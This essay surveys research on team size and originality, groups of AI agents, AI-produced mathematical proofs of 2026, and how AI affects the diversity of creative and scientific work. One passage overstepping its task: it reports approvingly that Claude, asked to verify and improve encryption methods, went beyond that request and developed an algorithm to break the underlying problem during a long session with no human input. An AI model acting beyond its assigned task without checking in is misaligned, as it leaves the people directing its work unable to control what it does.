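Large teams may still be right for the problems they take on. More than 1,000 people signed the 2016 paper announcing the first detection of gravitational waves, which Einstein had predicted a century earlier. No small team could have built and run the detectors. The index treats such a paper as a development of earlier physics, which is accurate, but we can learn little from that about the paper's value.

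### What the disruption index misses

Critics argue that the index reflects citation habits as well as originality. In *Disruption Index Suffers From Citation Inflation*, Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli (2024) showed that longer reference lists lower the index. Suppose the paper in the example above had listed ten more sources. Ten of the 60 works that seemed to cite the paper alone might also cite one of those sources, and another 100 works might cite only the sources. Then x is 50, y is 30 and z is 120, so D falls from 0.4 to 0.1 although the paper's ideas are the same. In Petersen and colleagues' analysis, the relation between team size and disruption was very small, and it became positive for teams of eight or more.

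Missing data can cause the opposite error. If a database has no references for a paper, y and z are both zero, and D is x / x, or 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Vincent Holst and colleagues found that such papers had distorted an influential study of disruption over time. They could also distort comparisons between small and large teams if references are missing more often for small teams' papers.

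The index can also miss integrative creativity. If a paper joins two fields, its readers may also cite older papers from both, and it would then score as developing earlier work even if nobody had seen the connection before. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Brian Uzzi and colleagues (2013) looked for integration more directly by checking whether a paper cited pairs of journals that rarely appear together. Teams were 37.7% more likely than single authors to add unusual combinations to otherwise conventional work. So the evidence that small teams are more disruptive does not show that working alone is the best way to bring distant ideas together.

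Distance between colleagues also seems to matter. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu, 2023) used the same index on 20 million papers and 4 million patents. Teams spread across several cities were less likely to produce disruptive work than teams in one place, across all fields, periods and team sizes.

This may be compatible with the experiments in which separation helped. Lin and colleagues also found that distant colleagues were less likely to conceive ideas together and more likely to share technical tasks late in a project, a finding that doesn't depend on the index. A video call may be enough to pass on a result, but forming an idea together can take months of half-finished conversations, which are easier for people who work in the same building. Remote teams may also form because someone already has an idea and needs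 a specialist to test it, in which case distance would not be the reason the work was less original.

### Groups of AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can test the same group with many arrangements of links. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, Eleni Nisioti and colleagues (2024) had agents play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine simple things such as water and earth to make new ones. Groups whose links changed over time did better than fully connected groups, much as in Derex and Boyd's experiment. But the game's recipes are online, so the agents may have remembered some combinations from training instead of discovering them.

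The best arrangement for practical work depends heavily on the task. Yubin Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already fairly good at the task. Today's agents may coordinate better than the 2025 models tested, but extra agents will still have little to do on a task that can't be divided.

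Most of these comparisons measure success at set tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether connected agents form new ideas. They also don't establish how different the agents are at the start. Links can preserve or destroy variety, but if Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee had all started with version 2, they would have ended with version 3 under every arrangement. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to start out too similar because they have learned from the same data, though a developer can vary them by giving them different instructions, tools or starting points.

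## AI given more computation and more copies: the mathematics of 2026

AI developers can give a model more computation in three ways. They can train it for longer, with more data or more adjustable parameters. They can let the trained model write out more reasoning before it answers. Or they can run many copies of it as agents, which divide a problem or attempt it separately. Training changes the model, while longer reasoning and extra copies give the same model more chances to succeed.

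In 2026, developers used all three, and AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Mathematics is a good place to look for a qualitative gain because a computer can check whether a proof is right, and experts can often tell whether its ideas are new.

### What a thousand tries can do

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in n tries is

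1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 0.1% chance per try, 1,000 tries give 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Chance per try | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Repeated attempts cannot give a model an ability it entirely lacks, because a zero chance of success stays zero. But they can make a very rare success nearly certain, which may look like a new ability to anyone who sees only the final answer.

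A right answer is useful only if somebody can identify it. At a success rate of 0.1%, 1,000 tries produce on average one right answer and 999 wrong ones, and a person who picks one at random still has a 0.1% chance of being right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake. People therefore need a very reliable verifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones would pass about ten wrong answers along with the right one.

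Mathematicians have an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language in which a person or a machine can write a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the checking. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Lean can't check whether the statement proved is the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to do that.

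A verifier is even more useful if it can check a proof in parts. Suppose a proof has ten steps, and a model gets each step right one time in ten. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If the model can check each step before moving on, it needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in total. This works only if somebody already knows what the ten steps are.

Repeated tries also make a success harder to interpret. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, understood the company to have spent less than $2,000 on each, and pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest much greater ability than ten in a thousand. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI set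 up has since recommended that AI companies publish how they select their problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*.

### Following a known path

More computation and more copies help AI most when earlier mathematicians have already worked out the steps. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean version of what may be the longest proof people have ever written, the classification of finite simple groups.

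A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Performing any two in a row gives a member of the collection, and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification lists every finite simple group. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list was complete, in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

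*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents started from a blueprint of the argument, which they had to repair because the project found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that one published argument, for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, had a flaw, and that their proof took a different route around it. The work also produced a new result in group theory. But mathematicians already believed the classification, so the main gain is much greater confidence in it. This is the second level of gain, a better result on a set problem.

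Agents can divide this sort of work into very small parts. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s. Dozens of agents produced it in 11 days, using a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University group, helped to build. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a single tree of linked statements on which people and agents can work in parallel.

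Anthropic then gave the task to 1,000 agents without that platform, and they finished in 28.7 hours. The Russian report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how they organised themselves. One agent led and 999 helped. Within ten minutes the leader had set up a shared database for assigning tasks, exchanging notes and recording finished work. The leader soon postponed 47 tasks that the helpers had judged too hard for the time allowed, and moved nearly all the agents to ten easier ones.

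The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had earlier given less than a 1% chance of completion. The leader assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 smaller tasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and finished it after 28.4 hours. The second proof was about a seventh as long as the first. The comparison isn't a fair test of team size, though, because the larger team started with 47 proved results from the earlier project.

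Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job by hand, said we learned nothing about mathematics from the first Fermat project but a great deal about what computers can now formalise (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). That seems right, since every statement the agents were trying to prove was already known to be true.

More effort on a known approach can also settle an open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei, is well defined. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". He expects the other half of the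 problem, the mass gap, to take much longer because mathematicians have not developed a similar approach to it.

### Joining number theory to geometry

In other cases, AI models found ideas that the experts had missed. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid have 12 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points, as it does in the best grids. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements with far more pairs. It used algebraic number theory to build structures in many dimensions and projected them onto the plane.

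Philenews' *Η AI νίκησε τον Erdős* reports Buzzard as saying that the key ideas were already in the literature but that combining them took real ingenuity. It also quotes another mathematician, Samuel Mansfield, who suggested that people may never have seriously considered that Erdős could be wrong. A model that is equally likely to attempt a proof or a disproof has an advantage here, as does one trained on a wide range of work in both fields. The result is a new integration, the third level of gain, even though every part of it came from people. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, so they clearly understood the idea.

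### A shortcut through old algebra

An even better-documented case concerns two standard problems in computer science. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add to zero. For the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6, 9 the answer is yes, because −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two places on a map. This takes about n³ steps for n places.

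After decades of very little improvement, researchers adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent. They then showed that many other problems were at least as hard. A much faster way to solve any of these would also give a faster way to solve 3SUM or shortest paths.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. The exponent in the running time falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a million numbers, this reduces n² by only about 1%, and the reduction would not reach half until the list had roughly 10³⁷⁶ numbers. The algorithm also has enormous fixed overhead, so nobody will use it in its present form, but it matters because it shows that the supposed barrier does not exist.

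The main idea is pruning, which chess programs also use to avoid work that can't affect the result. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin grids of numbers, where only some entries of the answer are needed. Fast multiplication methods seemed useless for this because they compute every entry at once. Claude's algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks the multiplication into a tree of smaller ones. Claude's version skips the branches that contribute only to unwanted entries.

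This might not have saved much, because the wanted entries could together have needed nearly every branch. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic formulas and failed. The formula in Coppersmith's method, which Arnold Schönhage found in 1981, happens to let many entries share the same branches. Most of the difficulty lay in analysing how the branches overlap, so the discovery took more than searching through old formulas until one worked.

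How Claude came to the problem is evidence of recasting. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some encryption methods whose security rested on the hardness of a related problem. Claude instead developed an algorithm that solved that problem faster, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Trying to break an encryption method is a natural way to test it, so this was not a huge leap, but Claude went beyond the question it had been given. This partly answers the mathematician who argues, in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, that AI models would not have known how to ask the questions behind compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans much quicker.

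People have also understood the new algorithm well enough to build on it. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified it and derived further results, though they couldn't extend it to finding four or more numbers that add up to zero. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended the approach to sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms.

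Another group applied the algebraic approach to a problem about networks. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) reports that its authors suggested the approach to ChatGPT 6 Pro on 12 October, and that the model obtained the main result "with a little encouragement".

### The Unique Games Conjecture

A unique game is a puzzle in which each item must receive a colour, and each rule links two items so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. For example, a rule might require the second item to be blue if the first is red, and green if the first is blue. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find. A solver can colour one item, follow the rules to colour the others, and start again with a different colour if two rules conflict.

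The difficulty begins when no colouring obeys all the rules. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. NP-hard means that an efficient method for this task would also give efficient methods for thousands of famous problems that have no known efficient method.

The conjecture matters because many practical problems reduce to such puzzles. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups to separate as many pairs of rivals as possible. The standard efficient method guarantees 87.8% of the best possible number. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

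OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026. A proof of this kind must turn any puzzle from a known hard family into a unique game. It uses a code that spreads each piece of a solution over many items, so that random checks can expose a false solution. A correct solution must pass nearly every check and a false one must fail nearly every check, but a code that makes one of these easier to achieve usually makes the other harder.

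The model devised a new code based on a larger, hidden space. Small random changes within that space rarely alter an honest answer but are enough to expose a false one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of new tools in OpenAI's release, classes this code as a new gadget. With the code, a theorem that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had already proved applies unchanged, so the model invented one missing part of work that people had spent years on.

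The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had long worked towards proving the conjecture. Her husband published her messages about the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She also found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without help from an AI. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the new code guaranteed, it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper. She still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists.

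People were not far behind the AI. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) tells how Minzer and two colleagues hurried to publish a result after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), they had proved a weaker version of the conjecture, also using a new code. This makes it less likely that the AI used a kind of thinking people don't have. But the AI's result was stronger, and OpenAI released it with several hundred others.

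### Agents that share out the creative work

Developers have also tried to organise the search for new ideas. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns how much faster a quantum computer can be when its data has no helpful structure. David Turturean, at the company Physical Superintelligence, ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model on the conjecture. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the instances searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. They found a proof, which Lean has checked.

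Giving identical copies different roles may help keep them from all pursuing the same line of thought. But Turturean's paper doesn't compare the team with a single instance given the same computation, so we can't tell how much the division of labour contributed. Claude found its 3SUM algorithm in one long session.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean checked it and declared full confidence in it the next day.

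Many mathematicians were disappointed by how little they learned from it. Terence Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*) and compared it to strip-mining a landscape. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". We therefore can't yet say which level of gain the proof represents. It is certainly a better result on a set problem, but we can't tell whether it connects areas that mathematicians had kept apart until someone understands its argument.

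De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must be something people can share and learn from. By this definition, the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved. That conclusion seems wrong, because mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis in other work, which they could not do before November. They are right that an explanation is missing, but they can say so without redefining "proof".

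The explanation may come later. Tao has called for mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first and more on what he calls digestion, reworking a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof". The Komlós conjecture is an encouraging example. It concerns collections of arrows, each at most one unit long, in a space with any number of dimensions. János Komlós conjectured that one can always choose which arrows to reverse so that every coordinate of their sum stays within a fixed limit, which is the same for any number of arrows or dimensions.

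*Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) describes what happened after an AI research agent found the first proof, which was long and technical. Afonso Bandeira showed that much of its heavy machinery was unnecessary for proving a weaker limit. Karingula and Lovett then found an elementary proof. The first proof was apparently hard to read because of its approach, not because the result was beyond human understanding. Nobody knows yet whether the same is true of the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof is far longer.

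### Does training add new reasoning?

Developers usually train a model in two stages. They first train it to predict text, which produces a "base model". They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether the second stage teaches new reasoning or only makes the model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

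*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but as the number of tries grew, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

| | Problem A, one try | Problem B, one try | Average, one try | Average, 500 tries |
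|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has made the model much better at A, but it no longer produces the unusual approach that sometimes solved B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce nearly all the reasoning of the trained models.

Part of the base models' success may be luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that researchers often use for such tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, and 1,000 such guesses have about a 63% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' reasoning on hard problems and found correct solutions, so guessing can't explain all of their success. But when Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if its reasoning was also right, the trained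 model kept its lead on competition problems even with many tries.

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon and used too few kinds of problem. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the base model never solved, however many tries it had. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. Training narrowed the model's range on some mathematics problems where the base model was already strong, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that models usually lost more correct solutions through training than they gained.

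Failing every try doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a 1% chance of success on each try, since a model with that chance would fail all 256 about 8% of the time (0.99^256). But for a long argument, it hardly matters whether the chance was zero or tiny. If training raises it from one in ten billion to one in ten, the model can do something that it couldn't do in practice before, which is what qualitative enhancement means.

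The most relevant experiment for integrative creativity is *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first taught a model separate operations on strings of letters, such as reversing a word or repeating its first letter. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations. The model learned to combine operations in pairs it had not seen and in longer chains. Training it to imitate correct solutions instead did not teach it to do this. In this small, artificial setting, reinforcement learning taught the model a general way of combining skills that it had not gained from learning them separately.

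All of these experiments used much smaller models than those that produced the proofs of 2026. They suggest that short training on familiar problems mainly makes a model's existing reasoning more reliable, while longer and more varied training can also add new reasoning. The unit-distance result's combination of number theory and geometry looks like new reasoning, but nobody outside OpenAI can test how often the company's base model would have found it.

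An older dispute concerned the first stage of training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) listed tasks on which small models scored almost nothing and larger ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that strict marking had created many of these jumps. If a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 99% per digit, the figure is 90%, so steady improvement on each digit can produce a sudden jump in the score. A user who needs the whole answer still gains something that the smaller model could not reliably provide.

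### Misread pictures

Longer reasoning helps much less when a model has misread the question. If a model counts four chairs in a picture of five, an hour of reasoning about how many guests will have to stand can still give the wrong answer. Similarly, Kepler could not have found Jupiter's moons in Brahe's catalogue however fast he worked, because the catalogue didn't include them. Looking at the picture again could help, but only if the model detected a possible mistake.

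Repetition also works differently when a user needs every answer to be right. A model that is right with probability q on each independent try is right n times in a row with probability qⁿ. If q is 99%, the chance of getting 50 tries right in a row is about 61%. Real errors are not independent, so this is a rough guide, but it shows how a model with a very high score can still fail often in regular use. In a search for a proof, one correct proof is enough, because Lean rejects the failed attempts. But someone who asks an AI to read the dose on a medicine bottle gets a single answer, and can't check it if they can't read the label themselves.

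## Writers and scientists who use AI: more output and the range of ideas

Nobody has a checker like Lean for short stories, new products or research proposals, so people rely on human judges. A judge can decide whether a story is good, but can't tell from reading it whether many other people have written nearly the same one. Researchers who study AI and creative work therefore measure both how good each piece is and how much the pieces differ from one another.

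### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, while others could ask the AI model GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, or for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI ideas.

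| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +10.7% of the range | +8.9% of the range |

Usefulness here meant how well a story suited its audience and how likely it was to become a publishable book. The gains went mainly to less creative writers. Before the task, everyone listed ten words as different from one another as possible, a quick test of divergent thinking. High scorers gained almost nothing, while low scorers who could ask for five ideas wrote stories that were 10.7% more novel, which put them level with the high scorers.

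To measure similarity, the researchers used a language model that turns each story into a long list of numbers. Stories with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two lists, a and b, is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

If the lists were just (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score would be (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Two lists that point in exactly the same direction have a score of 1.

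On a scale from 0 to 100, the stories by people who worked alone covered a range of 8.1 points. Access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others, and the 10.7% figure is that shift as a share of the range. The shift is real, but someone who read two of the stories would probably not notice it.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories. Each writer saw only their own story, so they had no easy way to notice this.

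### When the range stays wide

Later studies mostly agree that using AI makes people's work slightly more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies and found more similarity among works that people made with AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a difference of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of works made with AI score higher for similarity than the average work made without it, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The effect was stronger when the task left little freedom, and weaker in open-ended tests of divergent thinking.

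*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, also found that people who used AI were more creative individually but had less varied ideas as a group. The results differed so much between studies, however, that the average is a poor guide to any particular use of AI.

Part of the loss of variety may come from how researchers set up the experiments. All the AI ideas in Doshi and Hauser's study came from nearly identical requests, so the writers were in effect drawing on a single source. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) gave GPT-4 one of the original requests 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91 out of 100. When they had a related model write as ten invented characters with different cultures, interests and styles of thinking, the average similarity between plots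 by different characters was 83.

Stories that people wrote using the varied plots were as diverse as those by people who were given no AI ideas. But the experiment produced only 97 stories, so it could have missed a small loss of diversity.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), another large experiment, found that ideas were more diverse overall when people saw many AI ideas before adding their own. When all the earlier ideas came from people, new ideas grew more alike as the experiment went on. This did not happen when many of them came from AI. The network experiments showed that people who copy one another can narrow a search without any AI, and here the AI ideas seem to have brought in material that the group lacked.

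Both results make sense if AI's effect depends on whether it adds a new source of ideas or replaces many sources with one. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) supports this view, finding that diversity fell as more people adopted the same AI agent and that using a variety of agents helped preserve it.

People's motives matter too. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomized trials. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote a pitch for a camera. Half had access to an AI assistant. Some could earn a bonus for being more original than others, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

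Most people with the assistant asked it for a complete draft, and the drafts were very similar. Many of the stories began with "I woke up". People's revisions restored much of the variety. Those offered a bonus for originality kept less of the AI's wording and wrote more varied pitches, but the technical quality was modestly lower. The difference in variety was not statistically significant in the smaller story trial, and AI users did not match the variety of people writing alone in either trial. People with more experience of AI relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts, so practice with the tools doesn't seem to solve the problem.

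### Ideas for products

A company choosing a new product needs one excellent idea and can discard the rest. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas from students and GPT-4 for products that college students could buy for less than $50. Potential customers said how likely they were to buy each product. The AI ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top 10%, so in a pool with equal numbers from each source, 35 of the best 40 ideas would come from AI.

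Persuasive wording doesn't explain this result. When the researchers had AI rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, customers were no more willing to buy the products. But raters found the AI ideas slightly less novel, and the AI ideas were clearly less diverse as a set.

Newer models produced more varied ideas, though still less varied than people's. Combining models from different companies increased the variety, as did giving a model randomly chosen personas or design constraints. Generating more ideas also helped. As the number of AI ideas rose from 100 to 1,000, they came to cover almost as much of the range of possible products as the students' ideas did. A quantitative increase can therefore make up for much of the lost variety. But some areas that the students explored remained hard for the AI to reach, and if its chance of proposing a certain kind of product is close to zero,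 even thousands of extra ideas may not help.

### Scientists who use AI

A story or a cheap gadget takes minutes to think up, but Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar pattern across scientists' careers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. The study, which Nature later accepted, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where many papers are about AI itself.

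Nobody could read that many papers, so the researchers trained a language model called BERT to judge from a paper's title and abstract whether its authors had used AI. They trained it first on papers from eight well-known AI journals and conferences. They then used it to find other journals that mostly publish AI research, and trained it again on those. Twelve experts labelled a sample of papers by hand. Measured against their labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, where

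F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of papers flagged by the model that used AI, and R is the share of papers using AI that the model flagged. If P and R were equal, both would be 87.5%. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the collection.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. They also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

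To compare the range of topics, the researchers placed each paper in a mathematical space where similar papers are close together, then measured the diameter of the region covered by batches of AI papers and of other papers. The diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. They covered a narrower range in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also clustered in topics with plentiful data, while a topic's popularity or funding had almost no relation to how much scientists used AI on it.

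Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds", because many researchers respond to the same popular work without responding to each other. They think AI encourages scientists to solve known problems instead of posing new ones.

### What the career study can't establish

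The scientists in this study chose whether to use AI, and those with more money, better data or more ambition may have been the first to try it. Hao and colleagues found that AI users still had an advantage over scientists with similar early careers, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

The way they identified AI users could also exaggerate the benefits. In their analysis of careers, anyone who had published an AI paper counted as an AI user. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, whoever wrote it, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 50 papers would have a 31% chance. AI users would then look more productive even if AI did nothing for them.

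The researchers showed that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics than an equal number of other papers. The abstract's statement that AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%" overstates this result. Even if every AI paper were about the same topic, the other 99% of papers would still cover nearly everything they covered before. Science as a whole would narrow only if scientists abandoned other topics to do AI research, which this comparison doesn't measure. AI papers may also look more alike than they are, because a study of rocks and a study of tumours will share some vocabulary if both use neural networks.

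Most of the AI in these papers was also very different from today's. It was mainly programs that classify images or find patterns in data. Hao and colleagues describe their results for language models as preliminary, and their method misses scientists who use AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. In its data, papers that used AI were more likely to combine existing knowledge in new ways, and they had more influence in both the short and the long term. The results depended heavily on how scientists used AI, and papers that adapted it creatively to their own field did especially well. These findings are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because a paper can make an unusual connection even while its field concentrates on a few sources of data. Hao and colleagues also found that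 the later work citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of ideas than the work citing other papers.

### A flood of papers

Language models have made papers much easier to write. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before formal review, roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They roughly doubled again in the next two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

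On 1 October 2026 the server limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a "stopgap" while the organisation decides what to expect of authors who use advanced AI. Gault (2026) quotes its complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several articles. The chair of its advisory council said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. The limit affects only those authors. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

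These numbers are good evidence that researchers can now produce papers faster, which is the first level of gain. They are weaker evidence about quality. Moderators see the worst submissions, and they can't easily tell how many good papers AI made possible. But even if there are as many good papers as before, poor ones can delay them, because the same volunteers have to check them all.

### Research ideas before and after the work

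In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues asked specialists in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language, to judge research ideas from AI and from other specialists without knowing which were which. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system looked up related papers, produced 4,000 short ideas per topic, discarded the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. Although only about 200 of each 4,000 ideas were distinct, the judges rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the specialists' ideas.

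For the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the team randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from one source or the other. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the results out of 10.

| Change in score after the work | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
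| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 to the specialists' 4.83. Afterwards the specialists' ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, but that difference was not statistically significant, and with only 43 projects the experiment can't show that the human ideas were better. It is clearer that the AI ideas' scores fell much more, which shows that reviewers had been poor at predicting which ideas would work.

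People can only guess whether a research idea will work until someone tests it. A reviewer may like a proposal to make a model more accurate by having it criticise its own answers, and only an experiment will show that the model can't detect its mistakes. Experiments check research ideas as Lean checks proofs, but they take weeks instead of minutes. An AI that produces ideas faster than anyone can test them is therefore of limited use unless it also gets better at choosing among them.

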